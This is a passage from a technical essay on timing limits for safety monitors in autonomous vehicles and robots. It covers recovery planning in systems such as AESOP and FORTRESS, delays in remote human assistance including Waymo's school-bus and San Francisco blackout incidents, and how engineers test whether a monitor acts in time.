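An explanation is worth reading if it can be checked against independent evidence before the monitor's deadline. Another sensor or a map may already have recorded whether a light is red, whether a vehicle is directly ahead or whether the speed limit is 50 km/h. If the explanation uses the fixed codes described earlier, the comparison takes about as long as a rule check. The evidence has to come from a different source, because a second program that uses the same foggy image may make the same mistake.

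Alpamayo writes its explanation before it computes the trajectory, so the monitor can start checking the facts while the model computes the trajectory. If the driving model would write the explanation anyway, the check is the only added delay. An explanation written only for the monitor is harder to justify because writing it also adds time. Alpamayo-R1's explanations are 7 to 30 tokens long, which would take 0.14 to 0.60 seconds to write at the speed assumed earlier.

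For the object 30 m ahead, the most useful explanation would be that it is only cardboard, but the monitor may have no other quick way to confirm this. A 0.2 probability of a hazard means odds of 1 to 4, and under the losses assumed earlier, driving on is worthwhile only if those odds fall below 1 to 20. The model would have to be more than five times as likely to write "cardboard" when the object is harmless as when it is a hazard. None of these studies measured that ratio. Until someone measures it, the monitor should ignore the explanation and brake at the last safe moment.

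## Gaining time by slowing down and keeping options open

Suppose the car approaches at 30 km/h instead of 50, and the object is again 30 m ahead when it becomes detectable. The car needs 5.0 m to stop, and it covers the other 25.0 m in 3.0 seconds. Sensing, communication, braking and the margin still take 0.67 seconds, so the monitor has 2.33 seconds instead of 0.50. But each kilometre takes 120 seconds instead of 72. A car that slows only when something looks unusual avoids most of this delay, though it has to start slowing early enough.

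### What fits into 2.33 seconds

Conventional checks fit in the available time at either speed. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which presents a driving system that consults a vision-language model to recover from problems, reports that verifying one trajectory takes 12 ms and verifying a batch takes 79 ms. The lower speed mainly helps checks and exchanges that use language models.

| Check or exchange | Time | Fits at 50 km/h (0.50 s)? | Fits at 30 km/h (2.33 s)? |
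|---|---|---|---|
| Four short labels from a vision-language model | 0.69 to 1.30 s | No | Yes |
| Adaptive reasoning in text | 0.74 s on average | No | Yes, on average |
| Three parallel rounds of debate and a verdict, 40 tokens each | 1.6 s | No | Yes |
| Chain of thought of 100 tokens | 2.0 s | No | Yes, if reading the images takes less than 0.33 s |
| Three rounds of debate in turn and a verdict | 2.8 s | No | No |
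| DeepSeek comparing a plan with its explanation | 3.75 s | No | No |
| Full reasoning in text | 6.58 s | No | No |

Complete driving models vary just as much. *AutoMoT* (2026) lists times of 0.43 seconds for SimLingo and 7.7 seconds for OpenEMMA. AutoVLA takes 1.07 seconds in its fast mode and 10.5 seconds in its slow mode, so a monitor at 30 km/h could use only the fast mode.

The car would have to go much slower with a general-purpose model. In *DrivingBench* (2026), several of these models drove a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they computed the next command. The median time before a new motion command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The car would have to approach the object at no more than about 18 km/h to allow for a 4.9-second check, and at less than 5 km/h, or walking pace, for a 22.2-second check.

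### Slowing down after the object appears

A car already travelling at 50 km/h can gain time by braking gently while a slow check runs. Suppose a fast detector flags the object within 0.05 seconds. Perception adds 0.20 seconds, communication 0.05 and brake build-up 0.30, so the car begins to slow 0.60 seconds after the object becomes detectable, by which time it has covered 8.3 m.

The spare distance is h = d − v²/2a, as in the control barrier function. At constant speed, the car uses up one metre of spare distance for every metre it travels. While the car brakes at a rate b, its stopping distance shrinks, so each metre travelled uses up only 1 − b/a metres. With b at 3 m/s² and a at 7 m/s², that is 0.57 m.

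| Braking during the slow check | Time for the slow check | Speed at the last safe moment for hard braking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 s | 50 km/h |
| 2 m/s² | 0.73 s | 44 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 1.01 s | 38 km/h |
| 4 m/s² | 1.66 s | 24 km/h |
| 4.5 m/s² | No limit | The car stops 0.2 m before the object |

Gentle braking at 3 m/s² can't stop the car in time by itself, but it more than doubles the time available for the slow check. At 4.5 m/s², the check no longer has a deadline, because the car will stop before reaching the object whatever the check finds. But at that rate, the car is carrying out most of the fallback for every object the detector flags.

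### How AESOP keeps several recoveries possible

A robot may have more than one fallback, and it can lose some of them while it waits for a model to choose. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) shows how AESOP, which combines a fast detector with a slow language model, prevents this.

The fast detector compares embeddings in the way described earlier. In the simplest version, its anomaly score is the negative of the cosine similarity to the closest stored match:

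s = −max (eᵢ · e) / (|eᵢ| |e|)

Here e is the new embedding and each eᵢ is a stored one. The detector raises an alarm if the score is higher than for, say, 95% of ordinary observations. The alarm starts a language model, which receives a description of the scene and a list of possible interventions. The model outputs either one of these interventions for the robot to carry out or a judgment that the robot can continue.

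Each intervention leads to a recovery region, a set of states in which the robot can remain safely for as long as necessary. For a delivery drone, this might be an alternative landing site. In every control cycle, the planner computes a normal plan p₀ and a recovery plan pᵢ for each region it is keeping available. In simplified form, it solves this problem:

minimise C(p₀), subject to

- every plan obeys the robot's dynamics and limits;
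- each recovery plan pᵢ ends in its region within T steps;
- all the plans, including p₀, start with the same command;
- all the recovery plans have the same commands for the first K steps.

C measures how well the normal plan serves the task, for example by its distance from the goal. K is the largest number of steps the language model may need, and T must exceed K.

All the plans share a first command, so the robot's next move keeps every planned recovery available. The K shared steps keep it from committing to one region before the model's answer arrives. After an alarm, the robot follows this shared part of the recovery plans, and K and T shrink by one at each step. It usually slows down, because that keeps more regions within reach. When the answer arrives, the robot either returns to its task or follows the chosen plan.

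The car could treat a stop before the object and a stop at the kerb as two recovery regions. The plans for reaching them would begin with the same gentle braking in the lane, and one would steer towards the kerb only after K steps.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner can solve the problem at the start, the robot will always stay within its limits and have at least one recovery plan. If the model chooses a recovery, the robot reaches the recovery region within T + 1 steps of the alarm and stays there. The proof reuses the previous plan, which is still valid without its first step and with one more step inside the region.

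The proof assumes that the planner's model of the robot's motion is exact, that the robot can stay in each region, and that the language model answers within K steps. It does not cover an unfamiliar scene that the fast detector fails to flag, or a wrong choice by the language model. The proof guarantees only one recovery option during normal operation, so the language model may have no alternative, although several remained available in the experiments.

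For the car, the hardest assumption to satisfy is that the limits stay the same. An object that appears 30 m ahead adds a new limit, and the previous recovery plan may pass through that object. The guarantee therefore applies only if the car was already driving slowly enough to stop within the visible distance ahead.

### What the 2024 experiments found

The researchers simulated 500 flights in which a drone encountered a hazard at a random time. With AESOP, the drone reached the region chosen by the language model in all of them. A planner that kept recovery plans available but did not account for the model's latency succeeded in 23%, because the drone continued its normal flight until the answer came and could then no longer reach the chosen region. A planner that started planning a recovery only after the answer came succeeded in 15%.

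These results support planning for the delay, but they don't show the language model would have answered in time. The simulation used an assumed maximum response time of 1.5 seconds, based on GPT-4 timings from another study. The drone's speed was limited to 1.5 m/s in each direction, so it could cover at most 2.3 m in any one direction in that time. A car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 21 m in the same 1.5 seconds.

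In a separate test, language models had to judge from text whether an unusual scene was dangerous for an air taxi. GPT-4's accuracy was 0.79 when it answered directly and 0.90 when it used a chain of thought. With the chain of thought, its rate of missed hazards fell from 35% to 11%, while its false alarm rate rose from 6% to 10%.

The team also timed the components using a small computer suitable for drones. The embedding took 0.028 seconds, and the object detector that supplied its text took 0.025. With a chain of thought and over a network connection, GPT-3.5 Turbo took 3.10 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.88, both more than twice the 1.5 seconds in the simulation.

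The real drone used GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose accuracy in the air-taxi test was only 0.77. The drone's planner looked 10 seconds ahead, so GPT-4, the most accurate model, would have been too slow for the demonstration flights. These models are now old, and the timings describe what was possible in 2024.

AESOP also tested the fast detector on simulated driving scenes, but did not test the planner on a car. The best language-based detector reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on normal and on anomalous scenes) of 0.95 when the object detector's mistakes were corrected first. With uncorrected scene descriptions, the same language-based detector's accuracy was about 0.70.

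### When the answer comes too late

For the real drone, Sinha and colleagues set K to 4.3 seconds, the time within which GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered 95% of 500 test queries. No answer took longer than that during the flights, but there were few alarms. If one answer in 20 is late and the delays are independent, the chance of at least one late answer passes 50% at the 14th alarm.

Once K steps have passed, the recovery plans no longer share a next command, and the robot has to choose one without the model's advice. AESOP has no rule for making that choice, and the researchers leave the question of whether a program could make it to future work.

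One solution is to choose one of the available recovery plans as the default as soon as the alarm sounds. If the model hasn't answered after K steps, the robot commits to that plan. It will still reach the region, because the planner has kept the plan feasible until then, but it loses the benefit of the model's judgement. Preferably, the default should still let the robot use a late answer. A drone hovering in a holding zone can still go to either landing site, whereas one that has landed in the wrong place may have to take off again.

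A larger K makes late answers rarer but requires the vehicle to drive more slowly. With the object 30 m ahead and no further braking, a bound of 4.3 seconds is feasible only below 20 km/h. A larger K also restricts the normal plan, because the planner has to find recovery plans that stay identical for longer.

### Preparing the slow reasoning in advance

Later systems try to finish most of the reasoning before an alarm. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS, which identifies places to go and dangers to avoid. While a drone flies normally, a vision-language model takes 5.8 seconds to mark possible landing places in the camera image. Another model takes 3.7 to 15.7 seconds to list about ten ways the flight could fail, such as coming too close to a person.

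FORTRESS then converts each type of failure into an embedding. It treats a place as unsafe if its description is closer to one of the failures than nearly all descriptions of safe places are. It can therefore distinguish a ladder from a person standing on one, even if nobody has listed that combination as dangerous.

When an alarm sounds, this safety check takes 0.011 seconds and the planner takes 1.28 seconds on average. In a simulated city, FORTRESS found safe plans for landing on a roof more than 90% of the time. When it failed, something unsafe occupied every roof.

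On written descriptions of driving scenes, the best version of the prepared check recognised 83% of unsafe scenes and 98% of safe ones. GPT-4o, judging the same scenes without preparation, took 0.49 seconds and recognised every unsafe scene, but it wrongly rejected 77% of the safe ones. OpenAI's o4-mini recognised 88% of unsafe scenes and 85% of safe ones, but took 2.68 seconds. The prepared check was faster than both models and raised far fewer false alarms, but it missed more hazards.

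With FORTRESS's timings, the car could not finish planning in time at 50 km/h. At 30 km/h, the average planning time would fit within the 2.33 seconds available, but a time two standard deviations above the average would be 2.38 seconds. The prepared destinations must also be stationary. Ganai and colleagues leave moving destinations, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work.

*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (2026) measured the delay when a robot arm has no prepared answer about which objects are dangerous near one another. Retrieving eight prepared answers took less than 0.02 ms. When the researchers removed the answer for a hot soldering iron and a power drill, a new query to a language model took a median of 2.11 seconds. An unfamiliar object on the road is likely to cause the same delay the first time a car encounters it.

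In some conditions, the car can slow down before there is any object to judge. Yang and colleagues describe a system that reduces speed before a snowy bend. They note that methods based on wheel slip measure only the surface under the car. A camera can recognise snow further ahead, while there is still enough grip to brake.

### Continuing on an older answer

Other systems keep moving at normal speed and use the slow model's answer when it arrives. In the system of Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, a planner for a pavement robot proposes new trajectories 5 to 20 times a second, and a vision-language model selects one of them a second or more later. By then the robot has moved, so it does not follow the selected trajectory directly. It adds a bonus to the score of each new trajectory according to its similarity to the selected one:

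score = planner's score + λ e^(−Δt/τ) × similarity

The constant λ sets the model's influence, Δt is the age of its answer, and τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ at 4 seconds, an answer has 61% of its original weight after 2 seconds and 29% after 5 seconds.

In simulation, the robot completed more than 80% of its runs with delays of up to 5 seconds. When it instead held the model's last choice, its success rate fell sharply once the delay exceeded 2 seconds. If the model returns no usable answer in time, the robot follows the planner's choice. That is a reasonable default for choosing between paths the planner has already checked for collisions. It would be a poor default for the car if the planner had mistaken concrete for cardboard, because the car would keep driving.

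*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) applies a similar idea to a driving model. A large network updates its interpretation of the instructions and the scene a few times a second, and a small network combines the latest interpretation with each new image. In a simulator, the car completed 94% of the route, compared with 37% for a model that repeated its old command between updates. The overall driving score rose only from 28.8 to 32.9. Such scores normally subtract for collisions and other violations, so the car probably went much further but drove less safely. These results come from only two runs per configuration.

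Like any stored verdict, an old approval needs an expiry time. *Approved Too Late* (2026) recommends recording the expiry time with what the monitor checked, when it checked and which fallback applies. For the car, approval to continue at 38 km/h should expire if the software accelerates back to 50 km/h before passing the object.

### When slowing or stopping is dangerous

All these methods assume that a slower vehicle is safer, but this depends partly on the traffic behind it. Suppose a driver is following the car at 50 km/h, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the car brakes hard at 7 m/s², the driver needs a gap of 23.1 m to avoid hitting it. If the car brakes at 3 m/s², a gap of 6.8 m is enough. A driver one second behind has a gap of 13.9 m, and so would avoid a collision if the car braked gently but not if it braked hard. Slowing gently while the check runs also warns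 that driver before any hard braking.

On a motorway, a stopped car is an obstacle. An attentive driver at 110 km/h would need about 124 m to stop, and so could hit a car standing just beyond a bend or the crest of a hill. A lane in fast traffic is therefore a poor recovery region. The planner should keep a hard shoulder or an exit within reach by leaving the outer lanes early enough.

A level crossing cannot be a recovery region, because a train may come. The car should enter only if there is room for it on the far side. If a check times out while the car is on the tracks, the car should default to driving off them, even though the default a few metres earlier was to stop. At 30 km/h, a car 4.5 m long clears a crossing 10 m wide in 1.7 seconds, which is less time than some of the slow checks take.

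Stopping can also remove options. The Corolla in *DrivingBench* could turn its steering wheel only while rolling. It took a median of 4.0 seconds to complete 90% of a steering change from rest, compared with 1.9 seconds when already moving. A model that repeatedly stopped the car to think therefore had more trouble in bends. A car like this could not swerve quickly from a standstill if another vehicle approached from behind.

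A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so it waits by circling, which requires space. At 60 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle is about 1.3 km across, and all of it has to be clear of terrain and other traffic. Even a drone that can hover can wait only as long as its battery lasts, so a holding zone does not strictly satisfy AESOP's assumption that the robot can stay there indefinitely.

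Ships may need to keep moving too. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) adapts AESOP's fast detector to an autonomous vessel. After an alarm, the vessel carries out a fallback manoeuvre until a person overrides it with a joystick. In scenes with a fire, the chosen manoeuvres took the vessel further from the danger than keeping its course or turning to starboard would have. The researchers also ran the full sequence on a real vessel.

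Waiting is easiest to justify when nothing else is moving. In *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026), the median call to the planner took 16.1 seconds, and the researchers paused the mission clock during each call. Pausing the clock makes plans easier to compare, but such tests cannot show what harm a delay would cause in traffic.

### The cost of frequent slowing

A detector that flags 5% of ordinary observations would raise an alarm every two seconds on average if it ran ten times a second. The rate can be much higher on unfamiliar roads. When Sinha and colleagues removed the test routes from the stored driving data, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 19% for the best language-based detector and to 57% for one that compared images directly.

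Short slowdowns lose little time. If the car brakes from 50 km/h at 3 m/s² for one second, then accelerates back at 1.5 m/s², it loses about 0.3 seconds. One false alarm every ten seconds would therefore add less than two minutes to an hour's drive. But the car would slow by 11 km/h 360 times in that hour. Passengers would find this unpleasant, and following drivers might stop treating the brake lights as a warning.

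Besides requiring two alarms in a row, designers can reduce the number of slowdowns by letting the car hold its speed until the slow check needs the extra time. When a car travelling at 50 km/h is 80 m from the object, the monitor has about 4.1 seconds, so a two-second check can finish without any braking.

A system that slows too often can still have a low collision rate. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues that a robot that is safe only because it stops constantly is not useful, and calls for researchers to report both the collision rate and how often each fallback occurs. For a car, they would also need to record how hard it braked and how close the following traffic was, because a gentle slowdown on an empty road matters far less than a sudden stop in a queue.

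## Asking a human for a decision

When a monitor cannot reach a decision, the vehicle can request one from a person. A driver in the car can take over the steering and brakes. A remote assistant responds to the vehicle's requests from an operations centre, usually without driving it. A remote operator steers and brakes the vehicle over a data connection. None of them can judge the object 30 m ahead within the monitor's 0.50 seconds, so people can help only when the vehicle has stopped, is moving slowly or has detected the problem from much further away.

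### A driver who takes over

Takeover time is how long a driver takes to start steering or braking after the car's request to take over. *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers were quicker in urgent situations and slower when holding a phone or tablet. A car at 50 km/h covers 37.5 m in 2.7 seconds, so it would reach any object closer than that before an average driver had responded.

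Drivers take longer when nothing is urgent. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control during ordinary motorway driving. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and those who had been reading a newspaper were slower and less consistent. These times may be too optimistic, because a driver can take the wheel before understanding the scene.

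*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that pedestrians and cyclists may not use. To hand control back to the driver, the system issues a transition demand. If the driver does not respond, the system performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand starts. In a severe failure, it may begin the manoeuvre at once. At 130 km/h the car covers 361 m in those 10 seconds, and if it then brakes at 4 m/s² it needs another 163 m to stop.

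The system therefore has to keep driving safely while it waits. The regulation requires it to manage all situations, including failures, and to carry out an emergency manoeuvre by itself if a collision is imminent. A collision counts as imminent when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent it. A car travelling at 50 km/h reaches that point 19.3 m from a stationary object. If it first detects the object at 30 m, it reaches that point in 0.77 seconds, long before most drivers would have taken over.

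### The delay to a remote assistant

Driverless taxis and lorries have no driver to ask, so their operators employ remote assistants. In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how long messages take to travel between their vehicles and these assistants. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) reports their answers. The table adds round-trip times, which assume equal delays in both directions except for Motional, which gave a figure for each direction.

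| Company | One-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | 0.30 s | 4.2 m |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | 0.50 s | 6.9 m |
| May Mobility, usual range | 100 to 140 ms | 0.20 to 0.28 s | 2.8 to 3.9 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1.00 s | 13.9 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | 0.38 s | 5.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 0.40 s | 5.6 m |
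| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 0.67 s | 9.3 m |
| Aurora and Tesla | None given | – | – |

A typical round trip therefore takes about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before the assistant has thought about the question. A round trip to Waymo's centres abroad would use up all the time the monitor is allowed. Waymo's figures are medians, so half of its messages take longer.

Most of the wait comes from the person. Markey had asked how long it takes someone to start handling a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to act once it has the answer. Most of the published delays cover only transmission. Waymo did estimate that the whole exchange, including the time to review the question and enter a response, takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

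If a person takes five seconds to answer, a car travelling at 50 km/h would have to detect an object about 93 m away for the answer to arrive in time. This distance includes 0.67 seconds of travel for sensing, communication, braking and margin, and 13.8 m to stop. A stopped car has no such deadline, although it may be blocking the road.

Aurora and the other companies assured Markey in their published replies (e.g. Aurora, 2026) that their vehicles can drive safely without remote assistance. Motional wrote that its vehicles typically ask for help while stopped or moving very slowly. Waymo wrote that its vehicles avoid collisions by themselves and that their requests are not meant to help with this. A collision in Santa Monica shows the same division of work. According to the NTSB, a Waymo vehicle travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit a student, who reported minor injuries. The remote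 assistant became involved only afterwards, calling the emergency services and later directing the vehicle to the kerb.

### Advice that the vehicle can reject

The companies argue that transmission delays matter little because the vehicle makes the final decision. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, gave this reason for not supplying a figure for the delay. If an assistant does not answer, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Zoox wrote that its vehicle would not follow advice based on an outdated image if the advice conflicted with what its sensors detected.

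Rejecting advice works well when the vehicle can check it against its own sensors. In its reply, Waymo described a vehicle that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. May Mobility's system also refuses commands that have expired. Often the vehicle does not need the answer. Waymo told Markey its vehicles resolve the vast majority of their questions before an assistant replies.

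Rejecting a human's answer is harder for a vehicle when it could not resolve the question itself. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

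The vehicle had already chosen the safe action, but a human's wrong answer led it to pass the bus illegally, as five other vehicles also did. Nobody crashed. A collision check would not have helped, because the lane past the bus may have been clear. The vehicle needed to reject the wrong answer about the bus, but it had asked because it could not determine that fact with confidence.

Markey's office argues that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances, and asks whether the assistant received outdated information because of a slow connection. The assistant was in Novi, Michigan, so the longer delay to Waymo's centres abroad cannot be the explanation. The NTSB's findings are preliminary, and it has not yet given a cause. A month before the incident, Waymo had notified the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, of a recall to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. NHTSA was investigating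 earlier school-bus incidents at the time.

One possible safeguard is to require more evidence for an answer that permits the riskier action. A wrong "Yes" from the assistant would only have made the vehicle wait longer, but a wrong "No" could have put a child in danger, so the vehicle could ask a second assistant before accepting a "No". If each assistant wrongly answered "No" for 1 in 100 active school buses, and their mistakes were independent, both would do so for only 1 in 10,000. The actual benefit would be smaller, since both would see the same images and might misread them in the same way. The second opinion would delay a stopped vehicle by a few seconds and give the assistants more work, which becomes a problem when many vehicles ask at once.

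### Queues and the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. One assistant for every 43 vehicles is enough if the vehicles send their questions at different times, but a power cut or a flood can make hundreds of them send the same question within minutes.

Suppose 300 vehicles send a request at the same moment, 70 assistants are free and each answer takes 20 seconds. The assistants deal with 70 requests in each round. The wait before anyone starts on request number n is

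wait = s × ⌊(n − 1)/c⌋

where s is the time per answer, c is the number of assistants and the brackets mean rounding down. For the 300th request, (300 − 1)/70 is 4.3, which rounds down to 4, so the vehicle waits 80 seconds. It gets its answer after 100 seconds, five times as long as on a quiet day.

A steady overload is worse than a single burst. These 70 assistants can answer 210 requests a minute. If 240 arrive each minute, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits about 86 seconds. The wait keeps growing until fewer vehicles ask or more assistants log in. Faster networks would hardly help, because cutting 0.2 seconds from each round trip barely shortens an 86-second wait.

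On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's vehicles can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

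In a timeline filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) says the first traffic signals failed at about noon, without causing its vehicles notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal and answers began to take longer. Some vehicles waited for answers at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its taxi service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing reports 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Only 829 Waymo vehicles operated there during those hours, so some must have stopped more than once. Two later accounts, KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, SFCTA (2026), instead describe more than 1,500 stalled vehicles. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. After more than 96% of the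 1,593 stops, the vehicle drove on by itself. After the rest, people had to retrieve it.

The invented figures above cannot fully explain the backlog. At 20 seconds per answer, 70 assistants could have confirmed all 7,000 crossings in 33 minutes. The real requests may have taken longer, or fewer assistants may have been available, since Waymo's assistants also serve other cities and can take only the types of request they are certified for. Waymo's accounts do not give the number of requests, the time per answer or the number of assistants on duty that evening.

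The stopped vehicles could also have made the queue longer. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who answers one vehicle at a time may not see that order. The first vehicle to get an answer may be stuck behind one that is still waiting, and may have to ask again when the traffic changes.

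The consequences extended to emergency services. SFCTA reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. According to KQED, a city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold on Waymo's phone line for first responders.

Continuing to wait is a poor default when no human answers a vehicle at a junction in time, even though it prevents a wrong turn into traffic. After a set time, the vehicle could treat the junction as a four-way stop and cross if its own checks showed the way was clear, or pull over before the junction if they did not. Choosing the time limit means weighing the harm from blocking an ambulance against the harm from a bad crossing, the same comparison of losses as for any other check.

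### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly reduced the number of requests its vehicles send. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, which gives vehicles there more context at a dark traffic signal, so they need help less often. In the invented example, halving the number of requests to 150 would cut the longest wait from 80 to 40 seconds. Doubling the number of assistants to 140 would have the same effect, but Waymo would need to find 70 more trained people at short notice.

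Waymo also added an internal alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark signals. During the blackout, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension of the service, and an earlier warning would let the company bring in staff or withdraw vehicles sooner. SFCTA lists further changes that Waymo described at a March 2026 city hearing, including more training for emergency hotline staff and a system for dealing with the most serious problems first.

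Outsiders cannot easily judge whether these changes are sufficient. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives could not say how many staff the company had added for surges. They also declined to promise that the vehicles would automatically receive the fire department's notices about areas to avoid. KQED later reported that a city supervisor was asking about another traffic breakdown, on 4 July 2026.

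### Driving from a distance

A remote operator needs a faster and steadier connection than an assistant, because every steering correction depends on a recent image. The remotely driven vehicle described earlier took about 0.39 seconds in total to deliver an image and carry out a steering command. Markey's office cites 2019 research by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues which suggests that even a 0.3-second delay can make remote driving dangerous.

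If the operator takes one second to react and the delay is 0.39 seconds, a car at 50 km/h travels 19.3 m before it starts to brake and 33.1 m in total before it stops, so it would hit an object that appeared 30 m ahead. At 16 km/h (10 mph), it would stop within 7.6 m.

Tesla told Markey in its reply that its operators can take control only when the vehicle is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). They may do this only when every other option has failed, for instance to move a vehicle out of a dangerous position without waiting for someone to arrive. Before they take over, the system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the vehicle. An impact at 10 mph has about a tenth of the energy of one at 50 km/h.

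An operator who sees the scene only through cameras can misjudge a kerb or a fence and crash even at walking pace. Tesla's reply provides little evidence about how often this happens. The company did not disclose its delays or how often its operators intervene, and it did not answer Markey's question about crashes in which remote assistance played a part.

Waymo has a more limited tool for a vehicle that has stopped partly in a lane of a fast road. A specially trained employee can prompt the vehicle to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle, until it is fully on the shoulder. When Waymo replied in February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

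### Rules on remote assistance

Markey's investigation found no federal standard for remote assistance and no established limit on its delay. Some companies do face individual federal conditions. Zoox, for example, operates under an NHTSA exemption that permits remote assistance and requires training and reporting. In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium published a voluntary industry guide under which a remote assistant may inform or advise the vehicle but may not drive it. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that Waymo follows this guide.

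California regulates more of the process. It has training requirements for remote assistants, and its Public Utilities Commission collects data on stops of 120 seconds or more in which a vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In the invented queue, none of the 300 stopped vehicles would appear in those data, because the last would get its answer after 100 seconds. The commission is also considering new rules for driverless taxis and asked Waymo about the blackout as part of that work. Waymo replied that the event raised no safety or reliability issues that the new rules should address.

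AB 1777, a California law from 2024, requires operators of driverless vehicles to provide, from 1 July 2026, a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. This limit would have greatly helped the dispatcher who waited 53 minutes, but it does not apply when a vehicle is waiting for a human to answer its own request. San Francisco cannot easily set a limit for that wait because the state holds most of the authority over Waymo. The city's mayor has since written to ask the state for tighter rules.

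GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a proposed change to UN Regulation No. 157, which includes rules on how lane-keeping systems hand control back to a driver. The regulation would no longer apply to systems that authorities have approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving systems. A manufacturer that chose this route would have to look in that separate regulation for the handover rules.

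## Testing whether the monitor acts in time

A monitor can give the right verdict in every test and still fail on the road because the verdict arrives too late, so tests also need to measure timing. For the car at 50 km/h, engineers have to show that the monitor finishes within its 0.50-second limit and that the brakes then stop the car before it reaches the object.

### The test procedure

Testing starts with measuring latency under full load. Engineers run the monitor on the car's computer alongside all the driving software, in the busiest scenes the car will meet and with the hardware warm. They measure the time from when the camera exposes the image to when brake pressure rises, because timing only the monitor's program leaves out delays between programs.

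As well as the average time, testers report the times exceeded by 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 checks, the longest time, the number of runs and the longest series of consecutive misses. The time exceeded by 1 in 20 checks is too coarse a measure. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95% of its robot monitor's checks took at most 16.4 ms, well within a control cycle of 100 ms. But at ten checks a second, about one check every two seconds takes longer than 16.4 ms, and the figure doesn't show how much longer.

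The next step is to delay parts of the system on purpose. The table shows what should happen to the car with an added delay if the monitor uses its full 0.50 seconds and the other steps take their assumed shares.

| Added delay | Result at 50 km/h with the object 30 m ahead |
|---|---|
| None | Stops 1.6 m before the object |
| 0.10 s | Stops 0.2 m before the object |
| 0.20 s | Hits it at 14 km/h |
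| 0.30 s | Hits it at 21 km/h |
| 0.50 s | Hits it at 31 km/h |
| 1.00 s | Hits it at 47 km/h |

If the car hits the object with only 0.10 seconds of added delay, one of the steps takes longer than the engineers assumed. If the car brakes by default when the monitor's time runs out, delaying the monitor should cause more needless stops but never a collision. Engineers therefore also have to test a delay in the brake command, because a timeout in the monitor cannot correct it.

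Tests should also cover faults. Engineers can stop the monitor's program, freeze the camera image, drop messages or shift one computer's clock. A shifted clock can make an image seem newer than it is.

Finally, engineers recreate hazards in a simulator or on a test track and record whether the fallback prevents the harm. A recorded drive is enough to measure how long the monitor takes to reach a verdict, but it can't show whether the fallback would have prevented the harm, because the recorded car doesn't brake in response to the monitor.

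### Finding the last safe moment by experiment

Engineers can use a formula to calculate the last moment at which a car can start braking and still avoid hitting a stationary object. When the outcome depends on something harder to calculate, such as the friction under a sliding load, they can find the last safe moment by repeating the same run and triggering the fallback at different times.

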